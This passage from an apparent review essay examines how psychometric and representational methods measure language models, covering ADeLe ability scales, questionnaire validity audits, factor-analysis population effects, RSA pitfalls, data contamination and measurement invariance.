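Zhou and colleagues start from the questions instead of the correlations between scores. In their method, ADeLe, published in *Nature*, GPT-4o follows written criteria to rate each question from 0 to 5 on 18 scales. Sixteen scales cover abilities and areas of knowledge, such as logical reasoning and natural science. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how much time it would take. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess. In an example from Microsoft's summary for general readers, *ADeLe*, basic arithmetic would get a low rating for quantitative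 reasoning and a proof from a mathematics Olympiad would get a much higher one. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with a consensus of human raters, at 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement.

To measure a model's logical reasoning, the researchers calculate its success rate on questions at each level of the logical reasoning scale. They leave out any question with a higher rating on another scale, because the model might fail it for a different reason. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates, and the model's ability is roughly the level at which its chance of success is 50%. An ability of 4 means the model gets about half of the level-4 questions right. Weak models fail many questions even at the lowest levels, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to difficulty in following instructions.

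This approach helps explain why some studies conclude that language models can reason and others conclude that they can't. Microsoft reports that one model can score above 90% on an undemanding "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a demanding one. These results are compatible if the benchmarks test different levels of the same ability.

Zhou and colleagues trained a program for each of 15 models, from the early Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1, to predict the model's success on new questions. Each program learned from the questions' ratings and the model's right and wrong answers. The full set had more than 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. The table shows how well the programs distinguished successes from failures. Each figure is the chance that a program gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and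 1 is perfect.

| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| The six most useful | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Unusualness, time and guessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

On benchmarks that the program was not trained on, the detailed ratings still predict better than a single difficulty rating, but their advantage falls from 0.11 to 0.05. Six ratings do almost as well on these benchmarks as all 19, although the researchers chose the six using data from every benchmark, which slightly inflates their measured performance. Good prediction therefore doesn't show that models have 16 or 18 separate abilities.

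The factors in the third row (unusualness, time and guessability) predict success fairly well, although they are not abilities that benchmarks claim to measure. Zhou and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks partly measure the wrong things.

The programs that produced these figures use the ratings and each model's record, but not its ability scores. Zhou and colleagues tested the ability scores separately with a simple formula. For each scale, it converts the gap between the model's ability and the question's demand into a probability, using the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model. It then averages the probabilities, giving low values more weight because strength in one ability may not make up for weakness in another. For example, 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.35 instead of 0.5. The formula scored 0.757, well below the trained programs' scores on familiar tasks. The ability scores carry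 information, but much of the method's predictive success comes from training on each model's answers.

Microsoft says ADeLe predicts how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. This probably refers to the 0.881 score for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which measures how well the program ranks questions, not the percentage of its predictions that are correct.

One of the 18 scales, spatial reasoning, also failed a basic check. Among questions where it was the highest demand or tied for highest, models did not succeed less often as its rating rose. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks containing few questions that demand much spatial reasoning.

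### Human questionnaires and shuffled items

Questionnaires about attitudes have no right answers, but researchers can check whether a model's answers have the same factor structure as people's. If they don't, there is little reason to add up the model's answers into scales designed for people. A matching structure would still not show that the scores predict behaviour, and personality scores mostly don't.

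In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 13 statements about Amazon's product recommendations to four older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3). The statements covered how useful the recommendations are, how easy they are to use, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying from Amazon. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 248 people and concluded that the models generally met all the study's validity criteria, except Llama 2, whose answers about buying were not consistent enough with one another.

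Some of these criteria were easy to meet. For agreement with people, Li and colleagues required only that usefulness and ease of use both have a positive, significant effect on the intention to buy. Ease of use had the larger effect in people (0.65, compared with 0.22 for usefulness), but usefulness had the larger effect in all four models (in GPT-4o, 0.46 compared with 0.30 for ease of use).

The researchers' method of varying the answers may also have raised consistency. Changing the temperature did little to vary the answers, so they started each of 500 runs with a random answer to a random question. The model then answered the other questions with all the earlier answers in its prompt. A model that merely continued the pattern of those answers would produce consistent scales.

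In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested newer models more strictly and in a much larger audit. They had 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, answer 68 questions as if they were particular Lithuanian employees. They gave each model the profiles of 100 real people, with details such as age, education and job, and compared its answers with those of 263 employees.

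The models' answers often showed relationships in the same direction as people's. In people, a positive attitude to change goes with greater engagement at work, which goes with better self-rated performance. All but one of the models reproduced this chain, but its median strength was 0.42, compared with 0.16 in people. Of seven other chains that were not significant in people, four were significant in the models' pooled answers.

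In the models' answers, an average of 67% of the pairs of subscales that the researchers could test were also too similar to count as distinct, compared with 33% in people's answers. The models' answers were more internally consistent than people's in 79% of cases. High consistency, which counted in favour of the four older models, can therefore result from a model treating different attitudes as one.

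Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė then compared the factors directly, using a test that shows how much agreement would arise by chance:

1. They ran a factor analysis on people's answers to a questionnaire and another on a model's answers, with three factors in each.
2. They paired each of the model's factors with the human factor it resembled most.
3. They calculated Tucker's φ, which is the cosine similarity between the loadings of two paired factors. It is 1 for a perfect match, and researchers often take 0.85 as the threshold for a similar structure.
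4. They shuffled the items in the model's table of loadings, so that the loadings for one question might now belong to another, and calculated φ again. They did this 500 times.
5. They counted how many shuffled tables matched the human factors at least as well as the real one did. If *k* is that number, the *p*-value is (*k* + 1)/501, so the real match counts as better than chance at the 5% level only if *k* is 24 or less.

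| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.828 | 0.365 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.859 | 0.764 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.770 | 0.730 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.802 | 0.708 | 20 of 37 |

On work engagement, ten models did no better than shuffled items could. The highest φ among them, 0.856 for Nemotron 3 Super, would have passed the usual threshold. The seven models that fell short on work performance did so because their factor analyses did not produce a usable solution.

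Shuffled items can still match well when every item has a fairly high loading. Suppose four items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 in both people and a model, so φ is 1. Reversing the order of the model's loadings lowers φ to 0.59. If the loadings are instead 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the same reversal lowers φ only to 0.94.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's analysis of the human answers indicates that one general factor dominates the work engagement questionnaire. That is a more likely cause of the questionnaire's high chance level than its 17 items and three factors, to which the researchers attribute it. The work performance questionnaire has 18 items and three factors, but its chance level is less than half as high. When one factor dominates a questionnaire, even a model that matched people closely might fail the test, so the ten results don't settle whether the models have the wrong structure.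 On work performance, where the test can separate real matches from chance ones, every model with a usable solution passed.

Reproducing human patterns also doesn't require a language model. The researchers fitted a statistical generator to the answers of the other 163 employees and used it to produce answers for the same 100 employees. Its answers scored 0.82 on an overall index of similarity to people, compared with 0.81 for the best language model and 0.89 for the 100 employees' real answers. The comparison somewhat favors the generator, which learned from real answers to the same questions, while the language models were given only profiles.

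### The population problem

Factor analysis works from differences between test-takers, so its results depend on who takes the test. Suppose each model's scores on two tests equal the logarithm of its size plus separate random errors. If *V* is the variance of log size and *N* is the variance of each error, the correlation between the tests is

*r* = *V* / (*V* + *N*)

When *V* and *N* are equal, the correlation is 0.5. In a sample with a wider range of sizes, where *V* is four times *N*, it is 0.8. If all the models are the same size, it is zero. A researcher could therefore find a strong general factor, a weak one or none, depending on the range of sizes in the sample, without any change in how the models work.

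A factor therefore need not correspond to anything inside a single model. Two skills might depend on separate parts of every network but form one factor because developers improve both by training larger models. If every model processed negation in the same way, that ability would produce no factor, however much each model relied on it.

The same reasoning applies to people, but the problem is worse with language models because many of them are modified versions of the same few base models, so they are not independent cases. The leaderboard that Kearns used listed 4,576 models with only 64 distinct architectures. If a hundred versions of one base model are all good at sarcasm and bad at reading tables, the factor analysis will count that combination a hundred times. Ilić and Gignac reduced this problem by cutting their sample from 3,862 models to 591, whereas Kearns removed only models with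 incomplete results.

The population of models also changes quickly. Zhou and colleagues think that Burnell's team and Ilić and Gignac reached different conclusions mainly because they sampled different models. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests, which would leave weaker models out of the sample.

Questionnaire studies often sample many runs of one model, or many roles played by it, instead of many models. The 500 runs of each older model differed only in their random starts and the order of the questions, and each of the 37 audited models played 100 employees. Factors from such data describe how one model's answers vary with its prompt. Factors from data on many models, like the one from the 45 questionnaires that Plisiecki and colleagues gave to 50 models, describe how models differ from one another. The two kinds of factor could have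 the same name and similar loadings without measuring the same thing.

ADeLe avoids part of the problem because it calculates a model's abilities from that model's answers alone, so adding other models to the study would not change them. But the abilities still depend on the questions. Demands tend to occur together in existing benchmarks, which makes them hard to isolate, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this can distort the scales. Researchers also chose the 18 scales in advance, partly from theories of human intelligence, so good predictions don't show that a model's abilities are divided in the same way.

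Kearns suggests intervening in the networks to test whether the factors have internal causes. A researcher could disable a component that seems to support one factor and retest the model. If the factor reflects a mechanism in that model, performance should fall on the tasks with high loadings on that factor and change little on the others.

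## The arguments over what the measurements mean

Researchers who accept the same experimental results still disagree about what to conclude from them about a model. Most of the disputes are about whether inferences that psychologists routinely make about people also hold for language models.

### From matching geometry to matching representation

When two systems have similar similarity structures, researchers often conclude that they encode the same things or work in the same way. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that this does not follow, using networks simple enough to analyse completely. One set of weights, **W**₁, turns an input **x** into a hidden state, and a second set, **W**₂, turns the hidden state into an output. If **Q** is any transformation with an inverse, applying **Q** after the first step and its inverse before the second leaves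 every output unchanged:

(**W**₂**Q**⁻¹)(**QW**₁)**x** = **W**₂**W**₁**x**

But the hidden states do change, and so can the distances between them. Suppose two networks output how musical and how large an object is. Network A stores both numbers directly. Network B stores half the first and twice the second, and its output weights undo this scaling.

| | Violin | Cello | Hammer | Violin to cello | Violin to hammer | Cello to hammer |
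|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2.24 |
| Network B | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.24 |

Networks A and B always give the same answers, but the violin's nearest neighbour is the cello in A and the hammer in B. RSA between them gives a correlation of −0.16. A third network could have the same hidden states as A but report only size. RSA between it and A would give a correlation of 1, although the two networks do different things.

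Braun and colleagues also showed how much the hidden states of a more realistic network can change without changing its answers. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then rearranged its hidden states for 1,024 images until together they formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image the same digit as before.

Two systems can also have matching geometry while encoding different features. If every animal in a test set has eyes and no tool does, a network that encodes only "alive" and one that encodes only "has eyes" will have identical similarity matrices. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) lists this among published criticisms of comparisons between networks and brains, along with evidence that RSA is not robust to small changes in the inputs.

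RSA is also biased towards features that are easy to learn. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a network that learned to report two features of its input perfectly, one easy and one hard. The easy feature accounted for over half of the variation in the network's last hidden layer, and the hard one for only about 5%. RSA therefore made the network look very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks that both computed whether sums were odd or even looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple features.

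A single correlation can also hide how much agreement varies from one dimension to another. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) reports an overall correlation of 0.55 between people and an image classifier, but agreement on individual dimensions was about 0.80 at its highest and lower for the others.

Defenders of RSA can reply that training favors some geometries over others. Braun and colleagues found that if a network's output has to withstand small random errors in its weights, the best solutions all have the same similarity structure, which the training data determine. The expected error grows with the squared size of the hidden states and the output weights, so making either needlessly large increases the error. Requiring good performance on new data or resistance to noisy inputs does not have this effect. *Contravariance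 Theory* (2026) similarly predicts that networks will match closely if they solve hard tasks without superfluous parts. It adds that RSA and CKA can miss a real match because duplicated or rescaled features distort both measures, and it proposes removing these distortions before comparing networks.

Nobody has shown that large language models meet the conditions of these proofs. The hidden states of eight models agree closely, which suggests that their geometry is far from arbitrary but does not show that the models use it in the same way. Networks A and B would give identical answers to any question about similarity that they answered from their outputs, so those answers could not show which arrangement of hidden states produced them. A map drawn from such answers therefore describes a model's behavior, and linking it to the hidden states takes separate evidence.

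### Fair tests and identical tests

Giving people and a model the same prompt may not be a fair way to compare them. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that identical conditions can be unfair because each kind of subject has its own limitations. A test that requires speech, for instance, would hide what babies know about words. Sometimes a fair test requires different materials, which is why researchers who study how different species learn from rewards don't use money as the reward for rats.

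Firestone draws three remedies from research on image recognition:

- Give the machine human limits. Changes too small for people to see can make a network mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers made networks view images through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look like a dog to people.
- Give people the machine's limits. Networks label some meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", which seems bizarre until people have to choose from the same labels. They then agree with the networks more often than chance would predict.
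- Adapt the task to each. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but fail abruptly when the patch shrinks slightly. Networks showed no such sudden drop on patches selected for people, but they did on patches selected for networks.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses a study in which people did better than models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

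Researchers risk blaming every failure on the test, so that no result could count against a model. Millière and Rathkopf count a task demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. This criterion is hard to apply. For example, language models did well on puzzles that involve changing one string of letters in the same way as another, but did worse when the alphabet was scrambled. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which language models do badly. Researchers cannot tell from the scores alone whether counting is part of the ability or an extra demand, and Millière and Rathkopf recommend also examining the models' internal mechanisms.

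Fair comparisons can also confirm a difference. A chimpanzee taught sign language did not need a human vocal tract, but it still did not learn grammar. Firestone gives a similar example for image networks, which at the time could not learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. Neither a lack of suitable answer options nor people's limited eyesight could explain that failure.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* suggests treating the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. This distinction does not fit the largest models, which judge grammar better when prompted than when measured by their probabilities.

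For similarity judgements, an identical prompt tests how a model responds to that prompt. To claim that the model lacks a concept, researchers must adapt the test to the model, choosing adjustments that don't give away the answer before they see the results. Three example ratings may explain a scale to a model as practice trials would to a person, but in the loudness experiment they also revealed the curve the model was supposed to produce.

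### Recall of published data

Language models were trained on psychology textbooks, questionnaires and probably many published ratings, so their agreement with people may be recall. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on the content of four popular questionnaires. The models nearly always identified the trait or value an item measured, averaging 0.94 on an index where 1 is perfect and guessing on the Big Five gives 0.2. When told to choose the answer that would give a particular score on an item, GPT-5 missed by 0.10 points on average, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

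Neither of these results requires memorisation. Anyone who understands the word "reserved" can see that it concerns extraversion and choose an answer that lowers the score. The tests of wording are more direct evidence of memorisation. Given an item with its key word missing, the average model supplied the word 39% of the time and GPT-5 79%. But when the models had to reproduce an item from its number, their versions were on average no closer to the original than a general definition of the trait was. Newly written items would have shown how much of the models' success came from understanding alone. Han, Song and colleagues also leave open how much familiarity changes the answers models give about themselves.

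Researchers need new material to test whether models still agree with people on items the models haven't been exposed to. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of 53 studies found only one that compared models' predictions with human ones on new scenarios.

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) provides such a test for judgements about rules. In one published scenario, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent disturbance. A guide dog breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose, while an unruly monkey violates the purpose but not the wording. The researchers wrote new versions of the scenarios after four models had finished training, and collected new judgements from 115 people. In both the old and new scenarios, the wording and the purpose of a rule each influenced the judgements of people and all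 four models.

People gave the wording slightly less weight in the new versions (an effect of 2.78, compared with 3.08 in the originals), and so did every model. The researchers had not expected this shift, and no model could have copied it from a published result. It is still limited evidence, because the human shift was small (*p* = 0.036) and the four models probably learned from similar text. The new scenarios also stayed close to the old ones, with a parrot in place of the monkey, so a model could have adapted what it remembered.

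Each of the available designs rules out some kinds of recall but not others:

| Design | Example | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human data on familiar items | Ratings of musical notes | Copying the ratings | Using textbook knowledge |
| Slightly altered items | Notes shifted by a tenth of a semitone | Looking up the exact item | Rounding to a familiar item |
| New items and new human data | Rules about restaurants and parks | Copying items or answers | Adapting a similar item |
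| A pattern that people rarely describe | Shared digits in number similarity | Repeating a written account | Whether people show the same pattern |

Training on human data does not guarantee that a model will respond as people do. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites research on models that define a concept correctly but cannot apply it. In *To Words and Beyond* (2026), models' estimates of word memorability had almost no correlation with how well people remembered the words. After the researchers trained the models on examples, the estimates explained 53% to 59% of the variation in people's memory.

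How much recall matters depends on the claim. It is a serious problem for claims that the model arrived at the structure independently, or that the agreement will extend to unpublished items.

### Tests made for people

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare a personality test on a language model to a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot had died. Their argument starts from how psychologists give scores a meaning. A simple measurement model for item *i* is

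*X*ᵢ = α*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ*ξ + ε*ᵢ*

Here *X*ᵢ is the answer, ξ is the person's unobserved trait, α*ᵢ* is the item's baseline, λ*ᵢ* is its loading and ε*ᵢ* is error. Psychologists estimate the baselines and loadings from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. Suppose an item about worrying has a loading of 0.8 in people and 0.1 in language models. A two-point rise in the trait would raise people's answers by 1.6 points and the models' by 0.2, so the same answer would mean something different in each group.

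A test is measurement invariant if people with the same level of the trait give the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove language models lack a personality, but they argue that scores are not comparable between people and models until someone has shown that the test is invariant across the two.

They also criticise tests that a false theory would easily pass. Average human scores on the Big Five range from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. If half the items are reverse-scored, a model that answers "4" to everything will average 3, which is within the human range, because its answers to the reversed items count as 2. Tests of ability have similar problems. The benchmark MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a simple average gives law almost six times as much weight, although nothing suggests that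 law is a better sign of general intelligence.

The proposed alternative is to look for constructs on which language models differ from each other, some of which may have no human counterpart. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) had already urged researchers to apply psychometric principles to new tests instead of reusing human intelligence tests. Researchers would still have the problem of choosing a population of models, and the new tests can also fail, as when Contreras's questionnaire predicted little of the models' behaviour.

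A defender of triplet tasks can reply that these tasks don't need a scoring key, human norms or loadings estimated from other subjects. A researcher can map one model's concepts using only that model's answers, then check the map against answers that weren't used to fit it.

This is a good reply when the researcher describes a single model, because triplet tasks don't assume that models have human traits. Comparing the model with people raises the question of invariance again, because the comparison assumes that both interpret "most similar" in the same way. The human preference for "meow" over "rat" as the closer match to "cat" suggests that people and models sometimes interpret it differently. The results also depend on which objects researchers select and, in some studies, how many dimensions they choose.

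Sühr and colleagues do not want to abolish benchmarks, and they agree that benchmarks can rank models reliably even when the scores mean little. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking did not. However, such rankings are stable mainly among models with the same training data, so they are a poor basis for comparing a model with people.

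### Human likeness as a standard

A system can know a subject well and organise it differently from people, though most similarity studies treat closeness to people as the score to maximise. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in over 40 models, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s. They grouped the items by the similarity of each model's vectors and compared the groups with the human categories. The average score at each model's best layer was about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

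The models matched people less well within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers tested whether the vector for "robin" was correspondingly closer to the vector for "bird", and for most models the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2. They then measured how efficiently the groups summarised the items:

*L* = *I* + β*D*, where *I* = log₂ *n* − (1/*n*) Σ *n*_c log₂ *n*_c

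*I* is the information, in bits, that a group label gives about which of the *n* items it refers to, and *n*_c is the number of items in group *c*. For eight animals in two groups of four, *I* is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, while for eight groups of one it is 3 bits. *D* is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group, and β is the weight given to *D*, which the researchers set to 1. A lower *L* means a more efficient grouping. The models' groups always had a lower *L* than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues concluded that models compress aggressively while people preserve nuance.

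Much of this result may come from the method. The formula measures distances between the models' vectors, and the grouping procedure searches for groups that keep those distances small. People did not form their categories to be compact in that space, so those categories were likely to look inefficient. The typicality test is also limited, because a model could encode the fact that robins are typical birds without placing "robin" and "bird" close together. The study examined only vectors and did not ask the models which birds are typical.

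It found no detectable correlation between *L* and MMLU scores (−0.20). BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 on matching the human categories, as well as or better than models a hundred times its size. GPT-5.4's triplet map showed the reverse, so a model can have either resemblance to people or knowledge of a subject without the other.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model's solution cannot be general if it differs from the human one. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if people use another method. Millière and Rathkopf answer the objection that human minds are the only available standard of comparison by treating human abilities as a starting point for investigation, not as a requirement.

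In one case from the rule experiments, a less human response may be the better one. Telling people to answer quickly leaves them less time to think, but telling a model to do so does not reduce its computation. Some models ignored the instruction, and those that reproduced the human pattern most clearly tended to be smaller. Nunes and colleagues conclude that human alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for competence.

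To measure knowledge, a researcher should therefore use a standard independent of human similarity judgements. For animals, the test could be whether a model's map predicts which species share a diet or a recent ancestor. Similarity to human judgements is the right standard for other purposes, such as predicting how readers will understand a word or judging whether a model can stand in for survey participants.

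### What each side would accept as evidence

Lampinen and colleagues accept a pattern of activity as a representation if researchers can reliably read the expected information from it and altering it changes behaviour as expected. A correlation between similarity matrices meets neither condition. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) similarly criticises comparisons with brain recordings because very different models get similar scores and causal tests are rare. If the intervention experiments that Schiekiera and colleagues call for succeed, sceptics of this kind should be persuaded. If the experiments repeatedly fail, defenders will have to give up the claim that the altered hidden states produce the judgements. Steering experiments on magnitudes have so far given mixed results.

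People who suspect that a model is recalling its training data would want new items, unpublished human data and, ideally, a human pattern that nobody had predicted. If the model's agreement with people falls sharply on new items, defenders should accept that as evidence of recall, unless people also agree less with one another on those items. In disputes about competence, both sides could settle in advance which examples, formats and amounts of reasoning to allow the model. A failure under all the agreed conditions would then count as a real difference between the model and people.

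Sühr and colleagues ask for predictions that would probably fail if the theory were wrong. A triplet map could provide them if it predicted a model's confusions in another task better than word-use statistics or a consensus of other models did. Researchers who regard human likeness as a sign of quality could test that view by comparing equally knowledgeable models. If those with more human-like maps also learned new categories from fewer examples, or misunderstood users less often, there would be a practical reason to pursue resemblance to people.
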